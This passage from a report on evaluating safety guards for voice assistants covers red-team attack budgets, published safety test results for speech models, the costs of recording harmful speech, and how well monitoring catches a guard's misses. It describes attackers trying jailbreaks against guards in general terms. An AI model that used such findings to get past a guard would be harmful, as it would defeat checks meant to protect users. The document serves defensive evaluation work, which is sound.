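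The test ends when the attackers have used up the budget, or earlier if their success rate exceeds the limit for release. Before a failed attack counts in the guard's favour, the attackers should try it on the assistant with the guard switched off, because an attack that fails there too gives no evidence about the guard.

The developer needs to retest the system after any change to the guard, the speech recogniser, the assistant or its instructions. All the old attacks can be rerun automatically to check that earlier weaknesses haven't returned. But once the developer has trained the guard on successful attacks, those attacks no longer count as held out, and the attackers need time to look for new ones.

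### What developers publish now

Current documentation falls well short of this. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the releases of 38 speech models that can follow open-ended instructions, including four commercial models. Eleven documented safety tests and the languages used, and three more discussed safety without naming the languages. Only three of the 38 documented tests in more than one language. SeaLLMs-Audio covered English, Indonesian, Thai and Vietnamese, and Raon Speech covered English and Korean. Phi-4-Multimodal covered eight languages, but its test data are not public.

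For the commercial models, Savoldi and colleagues found the following:

| Product | Safety measures documented | Safety tests documented |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Yes | Automatic and manual, with text and image inputs |
| Nova 2.0 Sonic | Yes | Automatic and manual, with no languages or input types given |
| gpt-realtime-2 | Yes | None |
| Grok Voice Agent | No | None |

The survey covers assistants, whose developers may run unpublished tests. Still, companies sell products in far more languages than they document. OpenAI launched gpt-realtime-2 together with a translation model that accepts more than 70 input languages.

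OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), published in July, gives more detail about the company's newer voice models. OpenAI tested them on recordings from users who had agreed to share their conversations, and on synthetic speech written to cover difficult cases. These are some of the safety scores, where 1 is best, for GPT-Live-1 and the Advanced Voice Mode model it replaced:

| Category | Real users, old model | Real users, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic, old model | Synthetic, GPT-Live-1 |
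|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |

On emotional reliance, GPT-Live-1 did much better than the old model with synthetic speech but slightly worse with real users. OpenAI warns that good results on the synthetic set may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and some users keep pushing for unsafe answers. This is a good reason to include real recordings in a held-out test. The real-user set favours the new model somewhat, because OpenAI built the set around cases that the old models handled badly. Some of those failures would have happened by chance, and any replacement would probably avoid them.

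OpenAI reports that the drop from 0.88 to 0.82 was not statistically significant, but does not give the number of recordings. If the scores are simple pass rates and OpenAI used a standard test for two independent samples, that category had fewer than about 270 recordings. OpenAI gives no results by language, accent or background noise. It also says it transcribed the real recordings before generating replies, so it is unclear whether the model received the original audio.

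None of these scores measures a guard, and OpenAI does not publish a miss rate or false-alarm rate for GPT-Live's live safety checks. Its internal and external attackers used several languages and audio distortions, but the system-level protections were switched off, so they tested only the assistant's own training. OpenAI concludes that later rounds confirmed its fixes were robust, but gives no attack success rates or budgets.

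OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the October documentation for two general models, has separate sections on jailbreaks, multi-turn jailbreaks and prompt injection, which the GPT-Live documentation lacks. OpenAI has published safety assessments of voice since at least its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024). The audio risks listed there were mostly about the assistant's own behaviour, such as imitating a voice without permission, identifying speakers or producing violent speech.

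There appears to be no official standard for testing guards on spoken input. Hussein's safety gates could be a starting point, but they are designed for healthcare, and nobody has yet shown that they improve safety.

### Cost, delay and staged release

Running the guard would account for little of the time and expense that developers may object to in such testing. AudioGuard takes about 1.4 seconds per clip on one graphics processor, so it could process 153,000 clips in less than three days. Savoldi and colleagues paid $3 to $105 per assistant to run 6,118 items through three commercial assistants. At those prices, 153,000 items would cost about $75 to $2,600 per assistant.

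Recording harmful speech is much harder. Savoldi and colleagues' 52 volunteers produced about 1,500 spoken clips, roughly 30 each. At that rate, 153,000 separate recordings would take more than 5,000 people, while the 5,100-clip design would take about 175. In a survey afterwards, 61.5 per cent of the volunteers were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves speaking harmful content. More than half felt more responsible for harmful requests when speaking them than when writing them. Some also had trouble finding a private place to record.

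Savoldi and colleagues suggest a platform where developers submit models for testing without receiving the recordings, but lacked the funding to run one. This would protect the volunteers and keep the test clips out of the developers' training data. Developers could also use synthetic speech for most of the clips, with enough human recordings to check that the guard treats both alike.

Product schedules leave little time for this evaluation. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API* (2026) announced the model's release to outside developers on 10 September. Its successor, GPT-Live-1.1, followed on 19 November, as the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reported in *OpenAI開放GPT-Live-1.1語音模型 AI能邊聊天邊處理任務* (2026). A full round of recording and attacks could easily take longer than the ten weeks between the releases. A developer could keep up by building the test set once,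 running it automatically on each version and giving the attackers less time for small updates.

Releasing the product in stages and monitoring it can also save time. DailyAI's *GPT-4o system card highlights weird voice assistant risks* (2024) describes OpenAI giving GPT-4o's voice features to a few early testers first. A small release limits the damage from a bad guard and exposes it to accents, rooms and conversations that are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Reviewers can also measure false alarms well, because they can check whatever the guard flags.

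Monitoring is much worse at measuring misses. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the guard misses 2.3 per cent of those, about one in 430,000 requests it passes is harmful. Reviewers who checked 100,000 of them at random would probably find no misses. If the guard missed 75 per cent, as VoiceSHIELD-Small appears to have done on JailbreakBench's plain requests, they would find seven or eight. So random checks can reveal that a guard is very bad, but can't confirm that it is good. Using a second, more sensitive guard to choose which requests to review would find more misses, but it would overlook any attack that gets past both guards.

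A developer therefore still needs a held-out test for misses before the first stage, but that test can start with only the conditions the first users will bring. A bank might launch its assistant in English through its own app, where it can limit repeated attempts by each customer. It could add telephone calls after the guard passes a test on telephone audio, add Hindi after a separate test with Hindi speakers, and leave money transfers until last.
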